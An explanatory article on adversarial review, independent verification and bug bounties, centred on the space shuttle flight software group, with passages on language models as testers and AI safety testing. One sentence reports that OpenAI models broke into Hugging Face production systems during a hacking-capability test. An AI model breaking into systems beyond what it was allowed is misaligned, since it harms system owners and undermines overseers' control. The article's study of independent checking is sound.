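# Adversarial Review Teams and Bug Bounties in Safety-Critical Software and AI Development

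## What adversarial review is and why it is used

In adversarial review, people are assigned to find faults in other people's work. Organisations use it mostly for software, and mostly where a mistake could kill someone or cost a lot of money. The reviewers may be a standing team, such as the people who checked the space shuttle's flight software, who worked under different managers from the people who wrote it. They may also be outsiders, as in a bug bounty, where a company makes a standing offer to pay for each valid fault they report under published rules. Security specialists also use the term "red team" for people who attack a system as an opponent would in order to expose its weaknesses.

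Engineers who build spacecraft and weapons call the team form of adversarial review "independent verification and validation", or IV&V. The reviewers belong to a different organisation from the developers, or at least to a different part of the same one. Most of the US Department of Defense's critical projects used IV&V by 1993, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993).

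### Faults, severity, verification and validation

A fault, or bug, is a defect in requirements, design, code or a trained AI model that can make the system behave wrongly. A fault can have no effect for years if the conditions that trigger it don't occur.

Severity ranks a fault by its worst consequence, regardless of likelihood. On the shuttle, severity 1 meant possible loss of the vehicle or crew, while severities 4 and 5 covered very minor errors in code or documentation. The shuttle's scheme did take some account of likelihood through a class called 1N, which the National Research Council describes as covering faults that could threaten life, but only through operations that established procedures ruled out, or under conditions thought to be beyond the shuttle's physical limits or its protection against failures.

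Verification means checking that a system matches its specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users need, which includes asking whether the specification was right. Engineers usually do both together, but the difference matters because software can pass every test derived from its requirements and still be wrong. Easterbrook (1996), in *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes*, gives the example of the European rocket Ariane 5, which was lost that year with a $500 million payload. He attributes the error mainly to new requirements, added since Ariane 4, that never reached every part of the design. He also cites an estimate by the software economist Barry Boehm that a mistake in the requirements can cost 100 times more to fix once the system is in operation than at the requirements stage.

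### Why authors miss their own faults

*The Art of Software Testing* (Myers, 2012) gives the textbook argument against programmers testing their own work. Programmers know what their code is supposed to do, so they may not notice when it does something else. If they misunderstood the problem, they will probably carry the same misunderstanding into their tests, and the code can then pass those tests and still be wrong. They also don't really want to find errors, because they want to be finished. Myers thinks that programming organisations suffer from much the same psychology, and advises them to avoid testing their own work where they can.

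Programmers seem to be good at finding most of their own mistakes but bad at finding a particular few, which a second group is there to catch. Kaner (2004), in *Software Testing as a Social Science*, calls it a myth that programmers can't find their own bugs. He takes an estimate by Boris Beizer, another writer on testing, that programmers make 150 mistakes per hundred lines of code, and compares it with the 0.5 to 5 that remain on delivery. On those figures, programmers and their tools remove between 96.7% and 99.7% of the mistakes themselves. The numbers are rough and include mistakes the compiler catches.

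One problem is that software testers tend to check that a program works rather than try to make it fail. Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues (2005), in *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, found that testers ran about four times as many tests designed to show that the program works as tests that challenged it. Expertise and complete specifications may reduce this bias, but skilled computer scientists still showed it. Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, pooled an original experiment and three replications and found that testers under time pressure favoured tests that merely confirmed the specification even more strongly. In interviews for *What leads to a confirmatory or disconfirmatory behavior*, twelve working testers also reported that time pressure encouraged confirming tests, while experience encouraged disconfirming ones.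 *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of published research, cites two studies that link confirmation bias in testing to more defects in production.

These findings apply to testers in general, including those who didn't write the program they are testing. Giving the work to someone else therefore addresses the shared misunderstanding but not the bias. Myers's remedy for the bias is to change the assignment. *The Art of Software Testing* defines testing as running a program "with the intent of finding errors", on the grounds that people are goal-oriented and find what their goal leads them to look for. The book also tells testers to write down the correct output before they run anything, since otherwise they will accept a plausible wrong answer because of "the eye seeing what it wants to see".

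Language models show a similar effect, though neither pride nor tiredness can be the cause. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had eleven AI models write tests for 318 pieces of Java code, each in a faulty and a repaired version. When the models saw the faulty version, 3.84% of their tests passed the faulty code and failed the repaired code, compared with 0.46% when they saw the repaired version. The share of tests that exposed the fault was 8.51% with the repaired version and 2.98% with the faulty one. When the models saw only a description of the code's purpose, which they had drafted from the faulty code, 4.50% of tests exposed the fault. When they saw both the description and the faulty code, 3.17% did. This suggests that a reviewer can be better off not looking at the code.

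Human programmers had written that code, so the experiment shows that existing work influences any reader, but it does not test the effect of authorship. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) did test it, by planting the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer and measuring how often each of 14 openly available models still reached the right result. On average, the success rate was 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap, so the models could correct the error but did not do so without the cue. The effect looks much smaller for natural mistakes. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The tested models also answer without a long chain of reasoning first. Reasoning models,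 which train on text full of self-corrections, may well do better.

### One fault and four people who might find it

Suppose a programmer writes the software that tells a train's computer where the train is. Ten times a second, the program calculates how far the train has moved, rounds that distance down to a whole centimetre, and adds it to a running total. The rounding loses half a centimetre each time on average, which adds up to 3 metres a minute and 180 metres an hour. The computer therefore places the train further back than it is and brakes late for a red signal. On the line the programmer has in mind, the train passes a trackside beacon that resets the total every two minutes, so the error never grows beyond about 6 metres, and the specification allows 10.

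The programmer tests his code on simulated runs from one beacon to the next, because that is how he pictures a train journey. Every run passes. He isn't careless, but his tests share his assumptions about the railway.

A colleague then inspects the code line by line. She is well placed to catch slips, such as a wrong sign or a total that fails to reset. She notices the rounding and asks about it. He says the beacons take care of it, which sounds right to her because she has worked on the same line for years. The code also meets the specification, which requires whole centimetres. She has her own work to get back to, which he will inspect next week.

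The separate test team starts from the requirements and has its own simulator. A tester whose job is to make the train fail wonders what happens if the beacons stop working, and runs a simulated train for three hours without them. The train ends up 540 metres from where the computer places it. The team files the fault at the highest severity because the worst consequence is a collision, even though the railway considers three hours without a beacon far-fetched. This is a failure of validation, because the code correctly implemented a specification that was wrong. The team would probably have missed the fault if it had borrowed the developers' simulator, which has beacons built in every two minutes.

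The bounty hunter starts work after release. She has no requirements documents or simulator, and perhaps only a second-hand control unit, so she is badly placed to find a slow drift over hours. But she asks what a hostile person could do, and discovers that a cheap transmitter can block the beacon signal. She may never learn about the rounding. If someone at the company compares her report with the test team's, though, they can see that an attacker could deliberately cause a fault the railway had dismissed as far-fetched.

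A fault of this sort killed 28 Americans in February 1991, when a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track and intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that hit an Army barracks. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, traced the failure to a tracking calculation that became less accurate the longer the system ran. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO found that nobody had expected a Patriot to operate continuously for long periods.

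A second team can also find faults from documents alone. Easterbrook describes a set of requirements for the space station's communications bus, written in English sentences with many uses of "and" and "or". The independent analysts rewrote them as a logic table and ran it through a checking tool, which found combinations of conditions for which the requirements prescribed more than one recovery action. The software would behave correctly only if it ran its checks in the order listed, but the document did not say that the order mattered. Presumably the writers knew the order so well that they never thought to say so.

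### What makes a review adversarial

An adversarial review has three features: opposed goals, separate bosses and a reward for faults found.

The developers must deliver a working system on time and within budget, while the reviewers must identify errors and risks. Easterbrook points out that these goals conflict whenever a reported problem would add expense or delay. He considers the conflict manageable as long as the two sides respect each other. If the developers come to see the reviewers as an enemy, they may withhold drafts for fear of looking bad in front of the customer, and the reviewers then see less of the material they need.

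Reporting to separate managers protects reviewers from the people whose schedule they disrupt. The National Research Council warned that a checking team that sits inside the development group and reports to the same managers is subject to peer pressure and may unknowingly approve the group's faulty decisions. A later section discusses how much separation is enough, and what kind.

Reviewers are rewarded for finding faults because reporting a serious one otherwise brings them mostly trouble. A report delays the release and irritates colleagues, whereas silence has no consequences for the reviewer unless there is an accident, and by then it may be hard to show that anyone should have spotted the cause. Not all independent checking offers such a reward. NASA's software guidebook, which Easterbrook quotes, called for independent checkers to have no stake in whether the software succeeded. A reward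 for faults deliberately gives them a stake, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate, which is one way these schemes go wrong.

### How it differs from code review, quality assurance and audit

Ordinary code review, like the colleague's inspection above, is cooperative. The author and reviewer are on the same team, usually have the same manager, and both want the change to go in. This kind of review is quick, takes little effort, and catches many problems. But the reviewer's standing doesn't depend on finding any, and the reviewer has some reason to be lenient because the two will soon swap roles.

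Quality assurance checks that people followed the procedures. Easterbrook compares software development to traffic on a road: quality assurance enforces the traffic laws, while verification and validation make sure that each vehicle is roadworthy, heads in the right direction and will arrive safely. On the invented railway, a quality assurance officer would correctly confirm that the inspection took place and that the colleague signed the form, but the train would still brake late. The National Research Council likewise wrote that attention to the process alone, without a detailed technical review of the product, does not guarantee a good product. It still supported process checks, because examining every part of a large system exhaustively is impractical.

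An audit compares records and practices with a stated standard, usually at a set time, and ends in a formal opinion for someone such as a regulator, a customer or a board. The railway's auditor might sample fifty signed inspection forms and conclude that the company does inspect its code as it claims. Auditors can be independent and strict, but they look for departures from the standard, so they won't raise the possibility of beacons failing if the standard doesn't mention it.

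### Rewards, and the interest from AI safety

People who find faults may be rewarded with credit within their organisation, public recognition, or money. Internal credit includes praise, promotion, or a team's reputation for catching every fault. Public recognition may come from a company thanking a researcher by name or a bounty programme publishing a ranking of its best hunters. Outsiders who report faults often receive both public recognition and money, whereas employees on a review team are paid a salary whether or not they find faults, and work mainly for internal credit.

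People concerned with AI safety are interested in these arrangements because the companies that build the most capable models also do much of the testing, and have an incentive to finish their models. Yudkowsky, in *AI safety mindset*, borrows the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's contrast between engineers, who think about how to make things work, and security specialists, who think about "how things can be made to fail", and argues that AI safety needs the second habit. Getting people to practise it may be harder. *Security Mindset*, which draws on a practitioner's more than twenty years of experience with software security failures, reports that leadership support, meaning incentives, was the most reliable predictor of an organisation's rate of security defects, though this is one person's experience rather than a measurement. The interest became more practical after July 2026, when OpenAI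 published reports on two incidents, in one of which its models broke into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026) examined both from the standpoint of chip and vehicle verification. A sequel, *V&V takes on pacing the frontier*, proposed that developers go back to the point where training went wrong, try a fix, and test it under severe pressure before continuing. Both were written by an employee of a verification company, who says he is reasoning by analogy.

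## The space shuttle's coders and verifiers

The best-known example of adversarial review is the IBM group in Houston that wrote the space shuttle's flight software. Computers steered the shuttle, and most of its systems had no manual backup. During launch and landing, four identical computers ran the same program and compared results, so that if one broke down the others could ignore it. This didn't protect against a fault in the program, which would affect all four computers at once. NASA therefore had another company, Rockwell, write a smaller program for a fifth computer, which the crew could switch to by hand. IBM's managers described this arrangement to Spector and Gifford in *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System* (1984) and said that no crew had yet needed the fifth computer on a mission.

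IBM won the contract for the main program in the early 1970s and owned the group until 1994, when Loral, a defence company, bought it. By 1996 the group belonged to Lockheed Martin and had 260 people, many of whom had worked on the shuttle for years.

### Two groups with separate managers

IBM's shuttle manager had two managers under him, one for design and development and one for verification and field operations, according to *Computers in Spaceflight* (Tomayko, 1988), a history of NASA's computing. The verification group was slightly less than half the size of the development group and used 35% of the software budget. The two groups shared no managers or staff, which let the verifiers adopt what Tomayko calls an "adversary relationship" with the developers. The verifiers assumed the software was untested when it reached them. They could also try to prove the requirements wrong if following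 them made the software unworkable.

Accounts disagree about the size of the verification group. Jack Clemons, an IBM manager, told Spector and Gifford that about 100 people were writing code and about 80 were verifying it, with roughly another hundred in support. The discrepancy may come from different years or from how support staff were counted. Either way, IBM employed many people to check code they hadn't written. But the two groups were separate for only one level up the management chain. Clemons ran verification from 1979 and both groups from 1982.

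The verifiers began writing test procedures months before there was anything to test, while engineers were still completing the requirements. The procedures gave the exact inputs and expected outputs for each test, including what should appear on the cockpit screens. Myers recommends the same precaution. The software for the first flight had to pass 1,020 of these tests. IBM didn't have the resources to repeat them all for later flights, so it made one verifier responsible for each module, who used a comparison program to list every change since the last flight, traced each change to a document that authorised it, and made sure someone tested it.

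The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission on the loss of the shuttle Challenger, examined the software in 1986 to learn whether the failings behind the accident extended beyond the booster rockets. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he writes that the verification group "takes an adversary attitude" to the developers and tests the software as a customer would. The group regarded any fault found at this stage as very serious and studied its origin, because the developers should already have made the program safe before the tests measured its safety.

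Feynman adds that such errors had turned up only about six times. The verifiers must have found more than that, since Clemons describes them filing many reports. Feynman probably meant faults that survived until the tests of a finished release. He says managers had recently suggested cutting back these expensive tests, which he thought would be a mistake because a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another. He advised NASA to save money by asking for fewer changes instead.

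### How a change went through

In the 1990s NASA had the group adapt the software so that the shuttle could navigate by GPS. The change involved 6,366 lines of code, or 1.5% of the program, and its specification ran to 2,500 pages, according to Fishman's magazine article about the group, *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996). The specifications for the whole program filled 30 volumes and 40,000 pages. NASA's manager for the project told Fishman that they were almost "pseudo-code", meaning that they described each step so precisely that the programmer had little left to decide. About a third of the work on a change came before any coding.

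Fishman's account of the GPS change ends there, but other accounts describe the usual process. A change began with a request, which could come from an astronaut, trainer, programmer or manager. In 1981 NASA and IBM were handling about 20 requests a week. A NASA board decided which ones to accept, and a new requirement took two years on average to reach the shuttle.

Once NASA and the group had agreed on the specification, a programmer wrote the code. Colleagues then read it to look for logical mistakes, and the developers tested each module alone and in combination with others. The verifiers also read the code. According to Tomayko, more than half of all reports that the software failed to meet its specification came from these readings.

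At first, the verifiers worked only from the requirements. IBM later had them read the code too, despite concerns that they would lose their objectivity. They studied the requirements and wrote their tests first, then read the code and added any further tests they thought of. Writing the tests first probably gave them some protection against the problem that Zhao and colleagues measured in language models, which wrote worse tests when they could see the faulty code.

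Clemons was convinced that reading the code was an effective way to find faults. He managed three departments that read code, then took over a fourth that only ran tests. The first three found many more faults per person, over half of them by reading. The departments worked on different parts of the software, so the comparison isn't fair, but he said he would make code reading mandatory if he could start again.

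Next, the verifiers ran the software in simulated flights. They loaded it into real flight computers connected to mainframes that imitated the shuttle and its surroundings. A verifier could start a launch, freeze it at any instruction, make an engine fail, then let the launch continue. Some tests compared the software with each requirement in turn. Others checked whether it could get the shuttle into orbit with different loads and broken parts, which could reveal that a requirement was wrong.

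When the verifiers were satisfied, NASA took over the software and tried it in its own laboratories and in the astronauts' training simulator for roughly six months before each flight. Clemons said that the people who ran the simulator had "rather devious minds" and thought of situations that nobody at IBM could have imagined. They found one of the worst faults in the software, although testing it wasn't their job.

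### What happened after someone found a fault

The group recorded every fault in a database that by 1996 went back almost 20 years. According to Fishman, each entry listed who found the fault, when and how they found it, how it got into the program, why each earlier check missed it, and how the group corrected it. The group used this history to predict how many faults a new version should contain. If the developers and verifiers found fewer than predicted, they kept looking until the numbers matched.

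After correcting a fault, the group looked for its root cause, changed whatever in its procedures had let the fault in and failed to catch it, and searched the rest of the software for similar faults. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who chaired the National Research Council's committee on the shuttle software, describes this routine in Communications of the ACM.

In one example, the shuttle's robot arm stopped moving during astronaut training. As the arm's wrist approached a full turn, a rounding error put the calculated angle past a full turn, which the software rejected as impossible. The fault wasn't critical, but the group searched the program for the same kind of calculation and found eight cases. Seven were harmless, but the eighth was in the routine that pointed the shuttle's main antenna, where it could have cut off contact with the ground at a critical moment. The group had already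 delivered the arm software for training, so the verifiers had missed both faults.

A more alarming case came in 1981, after a fuel spill had delayed the shuttle's second flight by about a month and the crew had returned to Houston for extra training. They were practising an emergency landing in Spain when all four main computers locked up at once. A module for dumping fuel had run once, stopped on the crew's command, and then started again without resetting a counter. The counter went outside the range the code allowed, and the program jumped to a location that contained no instructions.

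IBM's engineers noticed that three or four earlier and milder faults had followed the same pattern, in which a module needed several passes to finish its work and failed if something interrupted it. They gave the reports to three colleagues just out of school, who spent about a week and a half writing seven questions to ask about any such module. A random group of programmers and analysts tried the questions on a handful of modules, some of which had such faults. They found every fault but also raised several false alarms. The whole organisation then applied the questions to all the software and confirmed 17 faults. One of them would have disabled safety checks on the booster rockets during ascent, and IBM patched it before the flight.

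This search produced the clearest measured result of anything the group did. It found 17 faults that all the earlier tests and inspections had missed. But verifiers and developers searched together, so the result is evidence for the practice of correcting the process rather than for the rivalry between them. The search also depended on luck, because the crew might not have practised that landing if the fuel hadn't spilled.

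### Rivalry without blame

The developers tried to catch all their own errors before handing over the code, and the verifiers tried to find as many as they could. Ted Keller, the group's senior technical manager, told Fishman that the two sides competed over who would find the errors and sometimes fought "like cats and dogs". The verifiers complained that the developers' efforts cut into the verifiers' testing time. The developers also began formal inspections of their code, which they hoped would frustrate the verifiers. The verifiers claimed credit for some of the errors found before testing began.

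This competition suited NASA because the developers could win only by finding a fault earlier, when it was cheaper to fix. The argument about early finds also mattered, because verifiers who received credit only for faults found in formal testing would have had a reason to keep quiet about earlier finds until the tests started. There is no account of this happening, but it is an obvious risk when two teams compete for the same faults.

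The group combined this rivalry with a rule against blaming individuals. A senior staff member told Fishman that nobody was punished for making an error. Several people wrote and reviewed each piece of code, so they shared responsibility for any mistake, and the group looked for what was wrong with its procedures. Fishman's list of the database's contents includes who found a fault but not who made it. Losing to the verifiers may have hurt developers' pride, but it apparently did them no worse harm, so they had less reason to hide a fault or dispute a report.

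The group also didn't have or want star programmers, and it organised the work so that it didn't rely on any one person. Keller admitted that the procedures stifled creativity and said people should put their creativity into improving the process. This approach probably helped keep the rivalry friendly, since criticism of a piece of code was less likely to be an attack on somebody's reputation.

The teams competed with each other to get credit for finding faults. None of the accounts mentions a cash bonus for each fault, or any link between the number of faults people found and their pay or promotion. They also don't describe how the teams kept score, or whether there was an official score.

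### How good the software was

The National Research Council took its figures from IBM's own measurements. Fishman doesn't say where his come from, but they probably came from the group itself.

| | National Research Council (1993) | Fishman (1996) |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found early | About 80% before the build of a new version | 85% before formal testing |
| Faults found before handover | 98% before first release | 99.9% before delivery to NASA |
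| Faults found later | 16 reports of severity 1 against released versions since 1981; eight such faults in code that flew | One in each of the last three versions; 17 in the last 11 |
| Faults that appeared in flight | None of severity 1; 12 less severe | No figure |

The reported share of faults that escaped fell from 2% to 0.1% in three years, but some of this twentyfold improvement is probably due to a difference in counting. The two accounts use different checkpoints and may not count the same things. Fishman also reports that the group cut its error rate by 90% over ten years, which is only a tenfold improvement.

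The percentages also leave out faults that nobody has found yet. A group that finds 98 faults before release and two afterwards will report a success rate of 98%, even if another ten would appear under the right conditions. This makes new versions look better than old ones. In Fishman's figures, the last three versions had three errors between them and the previous eight had 14, or nearly two each. The group may have improved, but people had also had more time to find faults in the older versions.

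Even so, the software was far better than most. Fishman estimates that a commercial program of the same complexity would have had 5,000 errors. In a program of 420,000 lines, that is about 1.2 errors per hundred lines, within the range Kaner gives for delivered software.

Fishman calls the software "bug-free" and "perfect" shortly before mentioning the one error in each version. Leveson says such claims are untrue. Some faults nearly caused the loss of expensive hardware, and others kept missions from fully meeting their objectives, although the astronauts or Mission Control could usually step in. Of the 12 less severe in-flight faults that the National Research Council counted, three threatened the mission and crews worked around the other nine.

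Eight faults that could have destroyed the shuttle or killed its crew were in software that flew. They did no harm because the conditions that would have triggered them never arose. Another passage in the National Research Council's chapter gives the number as nine, which may include faults in the backup software. All nine needed several failures to coincide. Orr (2015) later catalogued such faults in the main program, separating those that flew from those that were in released versions but never flew.

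By January 1993 the shuttle had flown about fifty times without a fatal software failure, but that record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. When something hasn't happened in fifty attempts, a common statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the chance of it happening next time at three divided by fifty, or about 6%. The real chance of a fatal software failure was probably much lower, but the flights alone couldn't establish that. Feynman makes a similar point about NASA's claim that the shuttle as a whole would fail only once in 100,000 flights, which would take an enormous number of flights to confirm.

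NASA also flew with known faults. If a fault turned up shortly before a flight, or would cost too much to fix, NASA could leave it in place as long as it posed no immediate danger to the crew. According to Tomayko, descriptions of these exceptions filled over 200 pages by the seventh flight, in June 1983. Just days before that flight, an IBM employee discovered a fault in the compiler, and the group had to check more than 200 modules that had gone through it. NASA dealt with most of the exceptions while the shuttle was grounded after the Challenger accident. A 1992 flight still had 50 waivers, three of them for potentially fatal faults that NASA considered impossible to trigger in practice.

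IBM also defined "error-free" narrowly. Clemons told Spector and Gifford that it meant complete conformity to the requirements, so a mistake in the requirements didn't count. In 1992, for instance, the software failed to give a crucial answer during a satellite rendezvous, but IBM could still say it had coded the software properly.

The National Research Council also found that the developers' own inspections paid little attention to crew mistakes, hardware failures and other abnormal conditions. It cited a study by Herbert Hecht of two versions of the software, in which rare conditions were the leading cause of problems late in testing. Hecht thought that handling these conditions better earlier on could have prevented more than half of all the failures and more than two-thirds of the most severe ones.

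The verifiers could miss faults too, as they did before the first flight, in 1981. About 17 minutes before the scheduled launch, the backup computer failed to receive some of the data from the main computers, and NASA called it off. IBM traced the problem to two changes, made in 1978 and 1979. Together they had created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would start with their timing slightly wrong whenever someone switched on the first one. Tens of thousands of hours of testing hadn't revealed this. To save time, testers usually began a simulation from a saved point partway through, so they seldom switched the computers on. One of NASA's laboratories later spent eight hours repeatedly switching them on, and the fault appeared on the 75th attempt. NASA restarted the shuttle's computers and launched two days later with the fault still in the program, because it could affect the computers only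 at start-up.

### Whether the rivalry explains the quality

Fishman treats the 85% and 99.9% as results of the rivalry, but he also credits the detailed planning, the databases and the habit of correcting the process. He admits that the group had advantages most programmers lack. It had a single product, one well-informed customer and a budget of $35 million a year, or about $83 per line of code, which made it one of the most expensive software organisations in the country for its size. Fishman argues that the most important practices, such as finishing the design before writing code, are not expensive. That may be true of the planning, but a second team with its own simulators clearly costs a lot.

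Other accounts give the rivalry less credit or don't mention it. Tomayko attributes the success to strictly maintained requirements, which a small number of people wrote and everyone else had to follow. Leveson emphasises the process, the culture and NASA's close supervision. She also credits the computers' small memories, which stopped NASA from adding functions freely. She includes code reviews by verifiers among the good practices, but not competition between the teams. A NASA presentation, *Space Shuttle Software Development and Certification*, lists rigorous processes, trusted tools, measurement, and the removal and prevention of defects.

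Stable staffing probably helped the group write good software, but it seems to be only a partial explanation. Leveson says that errors usually resulted from temporary lapses in the process or periods of low morale, and Fishman describes experienced people who stayed for years, and one who left for a chip manufacturer and came back within the year. But the project's own review, *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, reports problems with morale and an unstable workforce, which were at their worst from 1993 to 1998. Fishman's article, which reported one error per version, appeared in the middle of that period. Unless many more faults came to light later, the group was producing some of its best software while its workforce was least settled.

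Separate teams are also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because IBM set up the verification group in the 1970s but the error rate didn't fall by 90% until the decade before 1996. During the 1980s, inspections became more rigorous, the tools improved and the record of past errors grew. The rivalry may have encouraged some of this, as Fishman suggests when he describes the developers' inspections. But in 1984 Clemons had already given a simpler reason for inspecting code carefully, which was that finding errors early saves money.

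The best evidence for the adversarial arrangement comes from Feynman's comparison of the software with other parts of the shuttle, all of which had NASA as the customer. He found that officials had gradually relaxed their standards for the booster rockets and main engines, often because earlier flights had survived the same problem. He found no such decline in the software, where an independent group tested every release and its results determined whether the program was safe to fly. He doesn't claim that the verifiers made the difference, though, and there are other possible reasons. One is that it is much cheaper to be strict about software, because a failed test uses up some computer time, whereas testing an engine until it breaks can destroy the engine.

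Nobody has compared two otherwise similar projects, one with rival teams and one without, so the size of the rivalry's effect is unknown. The verifiers probably improved the software, but they relied heavily on detailed specifications, simulators that let them test the program under realistic conditions, and NASA's funding for dozens of people to look for faults in code they hadn't written. The rivalry is the cheapest part of this arrangement to copy, and the shuttle provides no evidence that it works alone.

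## Whom the reviewers answer to

IBM's verifiers had their own manager, but that manager reported to the same boss as the head of development, and IBM paid all of them. After the Challenger accident, several outside bodies told NASA that the verifiers were not independent enough for software that could kill a crew. NASA hired an outside reviewer and eventually kept it, after trying for two years to get rid of it.

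### Three kinds of independence

The National Research Council distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence.

Reviewers have technical independence if they took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. The railway test team in the opening example had this independence, because its simulator didn't have the developers' beacons built in. Simulators and compilers are often too expensive to build twice, so the two sides tend to share them. The Council advises reviewers to test any shared tool themselves, since a fault in the tool can hide faults in the software.

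Managerial independence means that the reviewers belong to an organisation outside the one developing the software. They decide what to examine, how and when, and which problems to pursue. The Council also wants them to present their findings to the developers and the managers of the whole system at the same time, which presumably makes the findings harder to soften.

Financial independence means that someone outside the development team controls the reviewers' budget. Otherwise a manager who is short of money can take it from the reviewers, or pressure them by threatening to.

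An organisation can have one kind of independence without the others. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it answered to the centre's director rather than to the shuttle programme, but the programme supplied part of the office's funding.

### Four ways to arrange a review

The Council describes four common arrangements, which run from the most separate to the least.

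| Form | Who the reviewers are | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | An outside organisation that reports to a part of the customer not directly involved in the development | All three kinds of independence | Findings can reach the developers late |
| Modified | A separate company, but the same managers direct and pay both it and the developers | Separate staff, and some protection through its contract | The managers responsible for delivery control its work and its money |
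| Internal | A team in the developers' company, under different managers | Familiarity with the system and lower cost | The team shares the company's culture and its interest in profit |
| Embedded | A team that works beside the developers, under the same managers | The quickest feedback | Almost all independence, apart from the team's own integrity |

The US Navy used the classical form for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. IBM's verifiers were an internal team.

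Despite its advantages in the table, the classical form can delay feedback to developers. Air Force representatives told the Council's committee that the further a review team is from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings take to reach them. The committee reports this as the Air Force's experience and gives no figures, but the delay is plausible, because a reviewer at another company may first see a design in a finished document, when a reviewer down the corridor could have objected on the day someone proposed it. The Air Force still thought outside reviewers were worth having, because they had found errors that everyone else would have overlooked and because it believed that developers worked more carefully when a capable team was going to check their work.

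Outsiders also know less about the system. IBM estimated that a new employee needed at least two years to understand the shuttle's software. In 1992, IBM's staff had worked on that software for 13 years on average, while the outside reviewer's staff had worked on shuttle systems for an average of 6.7 years.

### NASA tries to drop its outside reviewer

In January 1988 an earlier committee of the Council reported that NASA ran its software checks well, but questioned their independence because IBM both wrote and verified the main program. A House of Representatives committee agreed. In May 1988 NASA responded by expanding an existing contract with Intermetrics, which assigned 40 people to check the shuttle's software at a cost of about $4 million a year. This was the modified form, because the shuttle programme office directed and paid both Intermetrics and the developers.

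Intermetrics wasn't a complete outsider, because it also supplied the compiler that turned the programmers' code into instructions for the shuttle's computers. Part of its job was therefore to check software that its own product had processed. It did report faults that led to corrections in the compiler, which is mildly reassuring.

The programme office soon wanted to end the arrangement, and the General Accounting Office (1991) reported its case. Of Intermetrics' 219 recommendations, NASA had carried out six, rejected 133 as invalid or as needing no change to the software, put off 29 minor ones, and not yet decided on the other 51. Officials said that the problems Intermetrics found were either insignificant or ones that NASA's own checks would have caught. They pointed out that no flight had ever had a serious software problem, and they thought the money would do more good elsewhere. Intermetrics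 hadn't contested any of NASA's decisions.

The auditors replied that independent verification provides extra assurance, and that ideally it should find no significant errors. This argument is weak because it would justify keeping even a useless reviewer. They made a stronger argument by quoting NASA's own guidebook, which called for a checker that was neither the developer nor the buyer of the software. NASA disagreed about how serious some of the findings were and said it had adopted every recommendation critical to flight. It promised to ask the National Research Council for another opinion.

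By 1992 the contract had shrunk to 24 people and $3.2 million a year, and the programme office planned to end it by October. The office told the Council's new committee that it would have kept the reviewers with an unlimited budget. It believed the software and the methods for checking it had matured enough to do without them.

The committee's interim report, published in July 1992, opposed the plan. According to the National Research Council, the outside reviewers had written or prompted 37 fault reports since 1988. Twelve concerned faults of severity 1, the highest level, which the internal checks had missed. Three more concerned class 1N faults, which only forbidden or supposedly impossible conditions could trigger.

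Part of the reason officials called such findings insignificant may be that severity ratings ignore likelihood. Seven of the severity-1 faults that Intermetrics found concerned aborts, in which the crew gives up the planned flight because something has already gone wrong. NASA waived six of the seven. A manager could reasonably think a fault unlikely to cause harm if it matters only after another failure. But a crew most needs the software to work during an abort, and the committee had found that the developers' own inspections neglected unusual conditions of this kind.

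The committee also argued that the contract was cheap. NASA was spending well over $100 million a year on the software, and Endeavour, the shuttle that replaced Challenger, had cost about $2 billion. Counting only the vehicle, the $3.2 million annual contract would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of losing a shuttle by 1 in 625, but nobody could say whether it did. The committee admitted that it could not accurately assess the risk of a software accident or compare it with other risks on which NASA could have spent the money. It did consider NASA's suggested alternatives, including a new compiler, and judged them less important.

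One of NASA's safety offices offered to take over some of the work. It would have checked that the developers followed their procedures, without examining the software itself, and the committee didn't consider that a replacement.

IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the engine software, objected to the committee's statement that the development process was "not adequate" without independent verification. Each said the evidence didn't support that conclusion for its own part of the work. The committee replied that it meant the process as a whole, refused to change the wording, and complained of a "parochial attitude" in which every organisation looked after its own interests. NASA gave way on the main question and made the outside review a permanent part of the programme, according to the National Research Council's final report.

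### Faults between two companies' programs

IBM and Rockwell may both have been right about their own software, because some of the worst faults lay in how the two programs interacted. One example is the failure that delayed the shuttle's first launch in 1981. It began with the timing fault described in the previous section, which occasionally appeared in IBM's main program when someone switched on the first computer. The main program could fly the shuttle normally with this fault. Garman (1981), then deputy chief of NASA's spacecraft software division, explains in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* why the fault still shut out the backup computer, which ran Rockwell's program.

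The backup had to be ready to take over at any moment, so it kept up with the flight by picking up the data that the main computers fetched from the shuttle's sensors. It also needed protection from a faulty main program, so if the main computers fetched data when the backup expected none, the backup ignored all further data on that part of the network.

The two programs also scheduled tasks differently. Rockwell's gave each task a fixed time slot, while IBM's ran whichever task was most important. IBM changed its program to start nearly all the regular tasks in step with a common counter so that the backup could follow IBM's program. A few tasks, including the one that fetched commands from Mission Control, kept their own start times, which caused no problems as long as everything else ran on time.

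At start-up, the timing fault could make the main program read the time as slightly later than it was. The scheduled start of its regular tasks then appeared to have passed, so the operating system postponed it by one cycle, and almost everything ran one cycle late from then on. The task that fetched commands still ran on time, which was one cycle early relative to the backup's schedule, and the backup cut itself off from the data.

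Everyone first assumed the fault was Rockwell's, since the main program had been running without trouble for almost 30 hours. Nobody suspected IBM's program until about an hour later, after an examination of the main computers' memory.

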